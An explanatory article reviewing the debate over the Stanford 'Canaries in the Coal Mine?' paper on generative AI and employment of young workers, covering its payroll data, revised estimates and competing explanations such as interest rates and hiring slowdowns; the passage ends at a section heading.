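# The debate over Stanford's "Canaries" findings on AI and entry-level jobs

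## What the Canaries paper reported and how it was received

In August 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, three economists at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, released *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a working paper on young workers and generative AI, the kind of AI that writes text and code on request. Using payroll records for millions of Americans, they reported that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen since late 2022 in the occupations where AI could take over the most work. Employment had held steady or grown for older workers in those occupations, and for young workers in jobs that AI can do little of, such as nursing aide. They put the young workers' relative decline at 13%. The title compares young workers to the canaries that miners once took underground because gas overcame the birds first.

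"Canaries" has had two revisions. The first, in November 2025, gave a headline figure of 16%, and the second, in August 2026, gave 19%, which is a different measure. The disputes throughout have been over whether AI caused the gap and whether a gap of that size exists outside the payroll records.

The paper drew attention partly because of its timing. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had predicted that AI could eliminate about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues cited in their November revision. The journalist Derek Thompson described how opinion had swung that year in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People*. In April he had suggested in The Atlantic that weak hiring of graduates might be an early sign of AI's effect on jobs, and several news organizations soon published stronger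 versions of the idea. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, then analyzed government data and found "little evidence of AI's impact on unemployment". The commentator Noah Smith read the research as strong evidence against the idea that AI was eliminating jobs for graduates or anyone else.

Chandar had reached a similar view a couple of months before the Canaries paper, using the Current Population Survey (CPS), the US government's monthly household survey. Across the whole economy, the jobs most exposed to AI showed no major disruption. But the CPS is too small to settle the question for young workers in particular occupations. Each month it included between 26 and 53 software developers aged 22 to 25, and estimates for groups that small commonly jump by 20% or more from one month to the next. The Canaries paper's main contribution to the debate was its much larger sample, drawn from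 payroll records that held between 250,000 and 350,000 people aged 22 to 25 every month.

### The payroll records and the exposure scores

The records come from ADP, the largest payroll processor in the United States, whose clients employ more than 25 million people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a subset covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They excluded part-time workers and kept only firms with earnings records for every month from January 2021 through July 2025, so that a client joining or leaving ADP would not look like hiring or firing. ADP has no job title for about 30% of workers. Because the analysis required each person's occupation, they dropped these workers from the first version. For the August 2026 revision, they filled in what they could from the same worker's earlier or later records.

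These choices produce a sample that does not mirror the wider economy. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledged in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that it leans toward larger firms and includes few with under ten employees. Manufacturing and wholesale trade are overrepresented, while retail, accommodation and food service are underrepresented. Occupations with high AI exposure also make up a larger share of the sample than of the national surveys. Because a firm had to survive the whole period to be counted, employment in the sample grew faster than in the country as a whole. These differences don't make the comparison between young workers inside the sample wrong, but they do mean that the size of the gap applies primarily to established employers that use ADP.

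ADP gave the researchers access to the data, and the lab funded the work. ADP has also promoted the results. On the day of release, its research arm, ADP Research, published *Yes, AI is affecting employment. Here's the data* (2025), a post whose title is more definite than anything in the paper's abstract. By mid-2026, ADP Research and the lab were running a public dashboard together.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into five groups, or quintiles, by their exposure to AI. Exposure depends on which tasks a job involves and how well AI can do them, as Chandar (2026) explains in the slides *AI and Labor Market Trends*. The main scores come from a 2024 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had the language model GPT-4 rate the tasks listed in O*NET, a catalogue of what each occupation does, and checked its ratings against human ones. Adding up the task ratings gives a score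 for each occupation. Health aides fall in the first and least exposed quintile, stock clerks in the second, production supervisors in the third, and marketing and sales managers in the fourth. The paper's standard examples of highly exposed workers are software developers and customer service agents.

An exposure score measures what a language model could do, regardless of whether employers use one. A developer at a firm that bans AI tools therefore counts as just as exposed as one at a firm that has built its workflow around them. The "Canaries" paper says that better data on which firms adopt AI would give a stronger test of causation.

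A second source, the Anthropic Economic Index, comes closer to measuring actual use. It sorts several million conversations with Anthropic's model, Claude, by the occupational task they relate to. It also separates automating use, in which a person hands the task over, from complementary use, in which the person works through the task with the model, learns from it or has it check their work. The index covers users of only one product and includes no observations of workplaces.

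Brynjolfsson and colleagues divided workers into six age bands and five groups by exposure to AI. They set employment in each group to 1 in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and tracked it from there. Splitting workers by both age and exposure helps rule out other explanations. If the job market had worsened for young people in general, employment should have fallen among young health aides too. If demand for software had collapsed, it should have fallen among developers in their forties as well as those in their twenties. Neither happened, which leaves causes that affect workers who are both young and exposed. AI is one such cause, though others could affect the same people.

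### The six facts of August 2025

The Canaries paper presented its results as six facts. The first was that employment of young workers had fallen in some occupations, most clearly among software developers. By July 2025, the number of developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late 2022 peak. For customer service workers of that age, the fall was nearly 11%, according to ADP Research, which corrected its figures for that occupation in October 2025. Employment of older workers in both jobs mostly grew. Among health aides, by contrast, employment grew faster for young workers than for older ones.

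The paper's second finding was that overall employment was growing robustly, but growth for 22-to-25-year-olds had stalled. The stall came from the occupations more exposed to AI. In the two most exposed quintiles, employment of that age group fell 6% between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of workers aged 35 to 49 rose by more than 9%. In the other three quintiles, employment grew by 6% to 13% in every age group, and young workers did no worse than anyone else.

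"Canaries" also compared occupations by how people used AI. Young workers' employment had fallen in occupations where people mostly handed tasks to Claude. The paper found no such pattern where use was mostly complementary, and the occupations with the highest share of complementary use were among the fastest growing.

The headline 13% figure comes from the paper's fourth fact. Exposed young people might happen to work at firms that had a bad few years, for instance because of higher interest rates, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran a regression that compares exposure groups inside the same firm in the same month. It includes a term for each firm in each month, which accounts for anything that raises or lowers employment across the whole firm, and a term for the usual size of each exposure group at that firm. The remaining differences show how much the exposed jobs grew or shrank relative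 to the firm's least exposed jobs. For workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed quintile, the result was a relative decline of 12 log points, a unit of proportional change close to one percent when changes are small. A fall of 12 log points is about 11%, so the 13% in the abstract is either a little high or rests on a slightly different estimate. For older groups, the estimates were much smaller and mostly not statistically significant.

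This regression covers a narrower set of employers than the rest of the paper. It includes only firms that had at least ten workers aged 22 to 25 in every month, which excludes most small businesses. The control removes the effects of shocks that hit the whole firm equally, but not of shocks that lead a firm to cut its junior office jobs and spare its other junior jobs.

The four figures that circulated most measure different things:

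| Workers aged 22 to 25 | Compared with | Change by July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers | Their own number at the late-2022 peak | Down nearly 20% |
| Customer service workers | Their own number at the November 2022 peak | Down nearly 11% |
| Two most exposed quintiles | Their own number in late 2022 | Down 6% |
| Most exposed quintile | Least exposed quintile in the same firms | Down 13%, relative |

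The fifth fact was that base salaries, after inflation, changed in much the same way whatever the worker's age or exposure to AI, so the adjustment showed up in the number of jobs rather than in pay. "Canaries" suggested that wages may be slow to change, or that opposing effects on them may cancel out. The last fact was that the pattern held up under a series of checks, such as excluding computer occupations, excluding information-sector firms, and looking separately at jobs that people cannot do from home.

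### What the headlines made of it

The first version was more careful about causation in some places than in others. Its abstract described "evidence consistent with the hypothesis" that AI was beginning to affect entry-level workers, and its introduction said that other factors might be partly responsible. Brynjolfsson was blunter, telling Thompson, "This is not a causal test, to be clear." But the subtitle referred to six facts about the "Employment Effects of Artificial Intelligence", which assumes causation, and later versions have all kept that subtitle.

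Much of the first-day coverage left out the paper's hedging. The boldest wording came from Mousicos (2025), in *AI Has Caused Entry-Level Employment to Drop, Says Study*, for the technology site Tech.co. Axios' *AI is already taking jobs away from entry-level workers* (2025) and Gizmodo's *AI Is Crushing the Early Career Job Market, Stanford Study Finds* were almost as definite. At Fortune, Lichtenberg (2025), in *First-of-its-kind Stanford study*, took the phrase "significant and disproportionate impact" from the abstract but omitted the preceding words about a hypothesis. Lichtenberg also wrote that the analysis "rules out" interest-rate shocks, though the paper claimed only to test for one class of them.

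Coverage also misdescribed the 13% figure, which is a gap between two groups, one of which was growing. Los Angeles Times' *AI makes it harder for entry-level coders to find jobs, study says* (2025) reported that employment had dropped 13% for people starting out in the most exposed fields, and Thompson described it the same way. Headcount across the two most exposed quintiles actually fell by less than half as much.

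Thompson's article is still the most useful record of how the paper changed minds. Thompson had come to think that the debate was "well and truly settled" against an AI effect, but the paper moved him back toward the suspicion of the April essay, and he called it the most compelling evidence so far. It persuaded him mainly through the precision of its payroll data and the contrast between exposed and unexposed jobs inside the same company. He quotes a Wall Street Journal article in which Brynjolfsson described a "clear, evident change" among highly exposed young workers. This claim about a pattern holds up better than most of the headlines.

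Within months, the same outlets were reporting doubts. In October 2025, Fortune's *The Gen Z hiring nightmare is real* (Roytburg, 2025) set the Stanford result beside a Yale economist's view of AI as a "lightning strike" and not a "house fire". In January 2026, Axios published *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI*, five months after reporting that AI was taking those jobs. The article described two Google economists' argument that the slump began before ChatGPT and followed the Federal Reserve's interest-rate increases. It also included anecdotes that the Fed's regional banks had collected from employers. Most contacts saw little effect of AI on employment so far, but one IT services firm had paused hiring while it considered using AI instead.

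By June 2026 the lab and ADP Research had a live dashboard covering 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations. Lichtenberg (2026) reported its April figures in *'It's not going away'*. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds was shrinking by 3.8% a year in highly exposed occupations and growing by 2% in the least exposed. Across all ages the difference was much smaller, with employment shrinking by 0.2% in highly exposed occupations and growing by 0.1% in the least exposed. "Whatever it is," Brynjolfsson told Lichtenberg, "it's not going away," leaving the cause open. Lichtenberg, however, blamed AI, writing that the technology was "eliminating the on-ramp" and that the finding had withstood every major counter-argument.

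Less than two months later, the August 2026 revision of "Canaries" listed three weaknesses: the gap shrinks after controlling for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP sample does. The paper now described its facts as "early, descriptive indicators" and not causal estimates.

The lab announced that revision in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which reported that the economy as a whole showed no sign of mass job loss but that the gap for young workers had widened. A Washington Post interview with Brynjolfsson on August 19 emphasized the first finding, and Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026) brought the interview to a wider technical audience. But in the passages Slashdot reproduced, Brynjolfsson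 also called the effects on entry-level jobs "real, persistent and widening". The day before the interview, OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) had contrasted graduates who blame AI for their trouble finding work with economists who were less sure. OPB cited a ZipRecruiter survey in which 47% of recent graduates said AI had already affected hiring in their field.

"Canaries" already stated in August 2025, as part of its second fact, that overall employment "continues to grow robustly". The version from a year later moved that point to the top of the list. The two versions therefore don't support the change of view that the "now" in Slashdot's headline suggests.

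## The authors' evidence for a role for AI, and how it has changed

In the August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen changed their headline number and some of their reasons for suspecting AI. A year earlier, their list of six facts included that the decline occurred within firms and that it held up under a series of checks. The new list omits both findings and adds two others, that the gap has widened since 2025 and that it comes from reduced hiring.

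### How 13% became 19%

The new headline figure is that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the two most exposed quintiles is 19% below the level that Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe as keeping pace. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in this age group fell by about 11% in those two quintiles and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 exposed young workers at the start, there were 89 at the end. If their number had grown like that of their less-exposed peers, there would have been 110, and 89 is about 19% below 110.

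Nearly half of that shortfall comes from growth in the comparison group, so it does not mean that 19% of exposed young workers lost their jobs. Total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less-exposed jobs offset most of the decline in exposed ones. The measure also assumes that, without AI, employment in exposed jobs would have changed as it did in less-exposed ones. If employers had hired many more nursing assistants for reasons unrelated to AI, the shortfall would have grown even if nothing had changed for junior accountants. Data on older workers give this assumption some support. Among those aged 35 to 49, employment grew by about 10% in the two most exposed quintiles and by a similar amount in the rest.

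The earlier headline figures, 13% and 16%, came from the within-firm regression, which compared the most exposed quintile with the least exposed. The new figure compares two quintiles with the other three, across all firms in the sample.

| Release | Data through | Headline | Type of estimate | Kept-pace shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | Within-firm | 15% |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | Within-firm | Not reported |
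| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | Kept-pace | 19% |

On the new measure, the gap clearly widened, from 15% to 19% in eleven months. Treating the headline figures as a single series makes the growth look faster, at almost half in under a year.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they prefer the new measure because it "requires no modeling choices", but it still depends on choices about the data, and how they fill in missing occupations matters quite a bit. When they use both earlier and later records, employment among young workers in the most exposed quintile is 0.88 of its November 2022 level. It is 0.93 when they use earlier records alone and 0.92 when they fill in nothing. The authors conclude that the method does not drive their findings. That seems right about the direction, since employment in the least exposed quintiles grows under all three methods, but the fall in the most exposed quintile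 is a third smaller without the filling in.

### The within-firm estimate weakens

The within-firm regression guarded against the effects of bad years at particular companies. The kept-pace figure has no such protection.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a rerun of the regression at the end of the revised paper's appendix. They had added eleven months of data, filled in missing occupations and improved the table that matches ADP's job codes to exposure scores. They ran it first with the original filters, which leave out most small firms, and then with minimal filters, which let in many smaller firms. The estimates below are in log points, relative to the least exposed quintile. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if there were no real difference.

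| Data and filters | Most exposed quintile | Fourth quintile |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 release, original filters | −11.7 (p = 0.02) | −10.5 (p = 0.02) |
| Data through June 2026, original filters | −5.3 (p = 0.26) | −12.8 (p = 0.02) |
| Data through June 2026, minimal filters | −6.8 (p = 0.03) | −11.3 (p = 0.003) |

With the original filters, the estimate for the most exposed quintile, the group behind the 13% headline, has fallen by more than half and is no longer statistically significant. The extra months of data are unlikely to be the reason, because the raw gap widened over that period. The authors attribute the change mainly to their data repairs, which moved some workers between exposure groups and added others to the sample.

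The 13% figure is therefore no longer a current finding about the most exposed jobs, though the new data don't refute it. A p-value of 0.26 on an estimate of −5.3 implies a margin of error of about nine log points either way, a range that includes both zero and the original estimate. The decline inside firms is now clearest in the fourth quintile, where it has held up under every filter the authors tried. With minimal filters, both the fourth quintile and the most exposed jobs show significant declines.

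Within firms, the fifth quintile, the most exposed, now shows a smaller decline than the fourth, which fits poorly with a simple account in which more exposure means more damage. The fifth quintile includes software developers and customer service representatives, the occupations that made the paper famous. The fourth includes sales managers, financial analysts, lawyers and graphic designers. The two groups may be too close in exposure for their order to mean much, but declines that grew consistently with exposure would have been better evidence that AI played a role.

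The weaker estimate also affects how to read the 19%. Across all firms, young employment grew by 18 or 19 percentage points less in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed one. Within firms, the difference is 5 to 7 log points. The two calculations use different sets of employers, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't split the gap exactly. Still, a good part of the gap seems to reflect which firms grew, and a smaller part seems to reflect firms changing their own mix of junior jobs.

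In the post announcing the revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote that estimates accounting for overall changes in firm hiring had become "more sensitive to specification choices". They said this raised legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI had caused and how far the results apply beyond the ADP sample. The revised abstract does not mention this change, although the November 2025 abstract had included the firm-level control in its second sentence.

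### Fewer hires rather than more departures

A group of workers can shrink because employers hire fewer people or because more people leave. To separate the two, Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted new arrivals and departures at each firm over twelve months and divided each count by the group's headcount a year earlier.

Hiring and departure rates have both fallen since 2022 for every age group and at every level of exposure. Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones, which is the opposite of what a wave of layoffs would produce. The gap that opened after 2022 between exposed and less-exposed young workers was in hiring. The authors also found no meaningful change in how often people left the group by turning 26 or by switching to less-exposed occupations.

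Swedish data show something similar. An article in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, reports a large fall in hires of workers aged 22 to 25 at employers with high AI exposure, and a change in departures only about a quarter as large. Swedish employers generally have to dismiss their newest workers first, and the law limits how freely they can dismiss anyone. American employers face far fewer restrictions, so it is a little more surprising that they too have adjusted through hiring.

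This pattern fits an AI explanation reasonably well. A manager who finds that a language model can handle some of a junior analyst's work can leave the next vacancy empty without dismissing anyone. But a general slowdown in hiring would also hurt the young most, because they are the ones trying to enter the workforce. Hiring and departures also affect each other. When fewer people quit, employers have fewer posts to refill. The finding shows how the gap arises, but several causes could produce much the same pattern.

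### Automating and complementary use

More specific evidence comes from how people use AI in different occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues took three measures from the Anthropic Economic Index: how much people use Claude for an occupation's tasks, how much of that use is automating, and how much is complementary. They put all three into one regression to see which best predicted the change in employment from November 2022 to June 2026.

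For workers aged 22 to 25, only automating use had a clear effect on employment growth. Growth was about ten percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on that measure. The effect was under four points for workers aged 26 to 30 and about half a point, too small to distinguish from zero, for those over 50. Among workers aged 41 to 49, employment growth was 2.4 points higher for each standard deviation of complementary use.

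The authors call this age pattern their most direct evidence on mechanism, and it is probably their best evidence that AI in particular is involved. It is hard to see why higher interest rates, which might well have reduced junior hiring in offices, would have done so mainly in jobs where people hand whole tasks to a chatbot. The result also held when the authors replaced the index's March 2025 release with three later ones. The effect for the youngest group was then about eight points.

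The evidence from complementary use is less convincing. In the later releases, its estimated effect on the youngest workers turns slightly negative, though still indistinguishable from zero, and the authors describe the pattern across occupations as mixed. In the March 2025 data, the occupations with the most complementary use include registered nurses and maintenance workers, and demand for their work could easily have grown for reasons unrelated to Claude.

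Another limitation is that the index records what people did with Claude in 2025 and 2026, after much of the decline had happened. It also can't show whether the firms that stopped hiring junior accountants were the ones automating accounting work. The automating share tends to be higher in occupations where people use Claude more overall. Including total use in the regression helps, but three related measures are hard to separate with about 620 to 675 occupations.

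Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest a reason why young workers would suffer most. Language models learn from text, so they should be good at codified knowledge, the kind that textbooks and written procedures can teach. New graduates have plenty of this, so AI would compete with them. Tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and mentoring, should be harder to replace. Older workers have more of it, so AI would assist them instead.

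To test the idea, the authors had a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, rate more than 7,500 ADP job titles from 1 to 10 on codified and tacit knowledge. They averaged the ratings by occupation and sorted occupations into high and low groups. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations high in codified knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in those high in tacit knowledge. In a footnote, they report that the first result loses statistical significance once they account for the share of college graduates in each occupation, while the second remains significant. The part of the theory about young workers is therefore hard to distinguish, in these data, from a worse job market for educated workers in general.

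### Where people use AI most

If AI is responsible, the decline should be steeper where people use it more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped states by how much their residents use Claude relative to the size of the labor force. In the states that use Claude most, employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile fell by about 19%. The decline was smallest in the states that use it least. The 19% figure is a plain fall in headcount and matches the headline figure only by coincidence.

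This check is useful but rough, because states with heavy AI use are likely to differ in other ways, including how many technology and finance companies they have and how fast those companies hired during the pandemic. By region, the gap between the most and least exposed quintiles was widest in the West and the Northeast, at about 26 percentage points each, compared with 16 in the South and 14 in the Midwest. That ordering fits AI use, but it would also fit a slump centered on office work on the coasts.

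### What pay can reveal

Lower demand for young workers would normally reduce their pay as well as their numbers, but the authors still find little sign of a fall in pay. A changing mix of workers could hide such a fall, so they looked separately at people who stayed at the same firm and at new hires. Among stayers, base pay after inflation grew somewhat more slowly in jobs more exposed to AI, but this was true at all ages. Starting pay for young hires had no obvious relationship with exposure.

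The ADP figures cover only base salary, leaving out bonuses, commissions, overtime and equity, which are largest in the well-paid jobs where exposure is highest. A software company could have cut junior employees' bonuses and equity substantially without the cuts appearing in these data. Even complete pay data might be inconclusive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite work by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, who argue that automation can raise an occupation's wages if it removes the easy tasks and lower them if it removes the expert ones.

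### Studies of employers that adopt AI

All of this evidence compares occupations or places. A more direct approach is to identify which employers use AI and check whether they cut junior jobs. Two large studies did this and found opposite results.

The American study, Hosseini and Lichtinger's *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), supports the authors. It used LinkedIn résumés and job postings covering 281,111 US firms from 2015 to early 2025. Hosseini and Lichtinger counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone whose job would be to build generative AI into the firm's work. They used a keyword search to narrow almost 200 million postings to about 600,000, then a language model to pick out the genuine integrator postings. They found 10,433 adopters, which made up under 4% of the firms in the sample but 16% of the employment.

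Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. From the first quarter of 2023, it began to fall at adopters relative to other firms, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower. There was no such change in senior employment. Hosseini and Lichtinger found about the same result when they compared junior with senior jobs inside each firm, which removes anything that affects the whole company. As in the ADP data, the fall came from reduced hiring, and departures of junior staff declined. At the adopting firms, junior jobs in highly exposed occupations shrank by about 7% relative to those in less exposed ones.

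The break comes suspiciously early. Most of these firms had not yet advertised for an integrator at the start of 2023, and few companies could have automated much within months of ChatGPT's release. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms held back on hiring for roles they expected to automate later, but acknowledge that they cannot test this directly. They note that the decline might be temporary if those expectations were too optimistic. A second analysis handles the timing better by measuring from each firm's first advertisement. It shows no significant difference in the two years before the advertisement and an 8% fall in junior employment two years after.

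For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations with high exposure to AI, such as software development, accounting, customer support and teaching. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to government records of each person's pay, hours and job through December 2024, then compared people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with those that had not, before and after the technology arrived.

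The study found that chatbots' average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the data rule out effects larger than 2%. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not differ from others in employment, hiring or departures, including among early-career workers. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reported that the null results also held for intensive users and for workplaces that had invested heavily.

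Humlum and Vestergaard found the "Canaries" pattern in Denmark, where early-career employment in exposed occupations had also fallen. But the decline was no larger at workplaces that had adopted chatbots than at those that hadn't. This is a bigger problem for the AI explanation than finding no decline would have been. Either something else caused the Danish decline, or AI affected young workers in a way that depended little on whether their own employer used it.

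The studies may disagree partly because they count different things as adoption. Advertising for a specialist is a rare and serious commitment, while encouraging staff to use a chatbot is common and may change very little. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that job postings capture the use of a general tool like a chatbot. Their own comparison group is also imperfect, because about 40% of its workers had used chatbots on the job even though their employers did nothing to promote them. The Danish data also stop in December 2024, a year and a half before the latest ADP figures.

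The larger difficulty is that firms choose whether to adopt AI. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's data, adopters had 546 employees on average, against 108 at other firms. Juniors made up 41% of adopters' staff, against 55% elsewhere, and about a quarter of adopters were in the information sector, compared with 6% of other firms. Companies like these could have been cutting junior jobs after a pandemic hiring boom even without any interest in AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger allowed for separate junior and senior trends in each industry, and they tested whether junior employment at adopters responded differently to changes in monetary policy. The result remained after both checks. But a firm that decides to reorganize may well hire an AI specialist and stop hiring graduates as part of the same plan, and controlling for industry cannot separate those two decisions.

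Bias could also run the other way and hide any harm to junior hiring. Growing companies may adopt AI sooner, firms may stop recruiting before they adopt it, and graduates whom adopters turn away may find work at firms in the comparison group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise several of these problems to explain why such studies are hard to interpret. They cannot run one with the payroll records because ADP removes the firms' names, so they cannot match the firms to outside data on AI adoption.

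## Interest rates, the hiring slowdown and other explanations

Occupations highly exposed to AI are mostly office jobs, so anything else that hurt office jobs after 2022, or hurt newcomers trying to get into them, could produce a gap like the one in the ADP sample. Critics have proposed several such causes, most of which were already under way before ChatGPT came out.

### Interest rates and the timing of the decline

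In March 2022 the Federal Reserve began its steepest series of interest-rate increases in four decades. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argued that this explains the "Canaries" pattern better than AI does. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI. They used 238 million US job postings collected by Lightcast and ranked occupations by the same AI-exposure scores as Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Postings for the most exposed quintile peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release, and fell sharply for the rest of the year. A hiring freeze reduces headcount gradually, as people leave and aren't replaced, so the fall in employment from late 2022 could have resulted from a freeze that began in the spring.

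They also thought the decline came too fast for AI to be the cause. Almost half of the fall among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, but OpenAI did not launch a version of ChatGPT for large companies until that August. In late 2023, fewer than 10% of large businesses told the Census Bureau that they planned to use AI in producing goods or services within six months. This seems the most convincing part of their case. Some firms may have stopped hiring in anticipation of AI, but that can't explain why job postings fell before ChatGPT existed.

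The link to interest rates in particular is weaker. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that about 38% of workers in the most exposed quintile are in information, finance, and professional and technical services, compared with under 2% in the least exposed. They regard these sectors as the most sensitive to the cost of capital. Postings for exposed jobs also fell further than others in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been responsible. That is good evidence that exposed jobs react strongly to economic shocks, but the 2020 shock came from a pandemic rather than a rise in interest rates.

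Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied in February in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), using estimates from a 2020 study by Gregor Zens and colleagues of how employment in each occupation responds to changes in interest rates. By these estimates, jobs exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to rates than other jobs. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little AI exposure. The decline in young workers' employment also appeared in occupations with both above-median and below-median sensitivity to rates.

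Brynjolfsson and colleagues conceded that the early part of the decline was at least partly due to factors other than AI. With controls for each firm's overall hiring, the decline becomes significant only in 2024. A 2024 start fits the pace at which companies adopted AI much better than an earlier one. But the date comes from this within-firm estimate, which has since weakened for the most exposed jobs. The August 2026 revision gives new within-firm figures for June 2026 but doesn't say when the decline now becomes significant, so the 2024 date is best treated as provisional.

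Both sides use the Zens study. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite it as evidence that rate changes hit workers with easily automated tasks especially hard, while the Stanford researchers use its occupation-level estimates. Those estimates come from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflect effects on goods-producing industries. They also don't distinguish young workers from older ones.

The main test in the August revision compares young workers' employment growth in the quintiles most and least exposed to AI. The gap was 17.9 percentage points before Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for interest-rate sensitivity and 17.8 points after. They acknowledge, however, that this control may be a poor measure of how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

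Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, tested the role of rates differently and got a very different result. Three of the five authors are affiliated with the Stanford lab that produced the Canaries paper. They used unemployment insurance records to estimate how likely workers in 22 broad occupation groups were to be claiming benefits, and let the effect of AI exposure vary with the Fed's policy rate. Exposed occupations show a large worsening after ChatGPT, but it is no longer significant once the interest-rate term is included. However, the data cover claimants of all ages, and few new graduates qualify for benefits, so the study tests the general claim about exposed jobs more than the claim about young workers.

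An estimate from the Census Bureau falls between the two. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment through mid-2025 to monetary policy shocks, but finds no evidence that they explain the rapid fall in hiring where AI exposure is highest. Interest rates have also stabilized and then fallen while the gap in the ADP sample has kept widening. Higher rates probably contributed to the early decline, but they seem less likely to have driven the decline of the last year or two.

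### How a hiring freeze affects the youngest group

Iscenko and Curto Millet's second argument, which doesn't depend on interest rates, is that a pause in hiring can shrink the youngest group of workers without shrinking older ones. In a hypothetical occupation with 100 workers of every age from 22 to 65, 400 are aged 22 to 25. If employers stop hiring for a year and lay nobody off, the 25-year-olds turn 26 and leave that group, and no new 22-year-olds join it. It falls by 25%, to 300. The 26-to-30 group stays at 500 because the former 25-year-olds replace the workers who turn 31, and older groups stay the same size for the same reason.

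A hiring freeze that applies equally to all ages can therefore look like a collapse in demand for young workers. This somewhat weakens one of the main arguments in "Canaries", that a general shock to exposed occupations would also have reduced employment of older workers. The postings data fit the aging account. In the most exposed occupations, junior and senior vacancies fell roughly in parallel from spring 2022, and junior vacancies stabilized sooner. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, also found little sign in Lightcast data of a distinct fall in labor demand due to AI.

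But a hiring freeze has the same arithmetic effect on young workers whatever causes it, including AI. A freeze alone also can't explain why young workers' employment fell in exposed jobs and rose in others. The freeze must have been deeper in exposed jobs, which Iscenko and Curto Millet say it was, but that difference still needs an explanation.

In a footnote to the August revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept part of the argument. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of their workers first enter at 22 or later, and a general slowdown in hiring could hurt them more. They therefore look at groups for which this difference is smaller. They find a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, although the younger sample is small and its numbers fluctuate. Aging probably exaggerates the gap between young and old workers, but it doesn't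 seem to explain the gap between exposed and less-exposed young workers.

### The "low-hire, low-fire" economy

Other economists, including William Rodgers and Alice Kassens in the St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026), attribute the weak entry-level job market mainly to the business cycle. Since April 2023, when the US job market was at its tightest, openings and hiring have fallen while layoffs have stayed low. Low layoffs protect people who already have jobs, but the drop in openings hurts newcomers, who depend on them. Among college graduates just entering the job market, the share with a job has fallen by 3.2 percentage points since April 2023.

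A week later, Rodgers and Kassens estimated how much each cause contributed in the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026). Falling job openings accounted for most of the deterioration in job outcomes among people aged 18 to 24. But rising demand for workers with AI skills accounted for about 45% of the fall in their employment rate and a third of the rise in their unemployment rate. (The shares can add up to more than 100% because other factors partly offset these effects.) This mechanism differs from the one in "Canaries". Rodgers and Kassens counted postings that ask for AI skills, a requirement that may shut out inexperienced applicants. They did not measure whether AI was doing anyone's work.

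The individual shares deserve some caution, because the same calculation implies that the contraction of manufacturing raised recent graduates' employment rate by 2.2 points, which is hard to believe.

Economic Innovation Group's *Smells Like Teen Unemployment* compares recent college graduates with teenagers. The teenage unemployment rate has risen four percentage points from its post-pandemic low, against 1.5 points for recent graduates, even though at most 8% of employed teenagers work in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment has also fallen more for young adults without a degree than for young graduates. The post suggests that tariffs, wars, interest rates and the unknown effects of AI have left employers too uncertain to hire. It distinguishes this uncertainty about AI from AI replacing young workers' tasks.

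The teenage comparison is weak because, as the Economic Innovation Group itself notes, teenage employment surged after the pandemic and has only returned to its earlier level. The figures for young adults without degrees are harder to reconcile with the AI explanation. But in the ADP sample, which includes only full-time workers, young people in less-exposed jobs did well, and a general slowdown should have held them back too. The slowdown is real and probably explains much of young people's difficulty in finding work. It explains less of the gap between more- and less-exposed jobs, unless employers became especially cautious about hiring office workers.

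### Tech overhiring and a change in tax law

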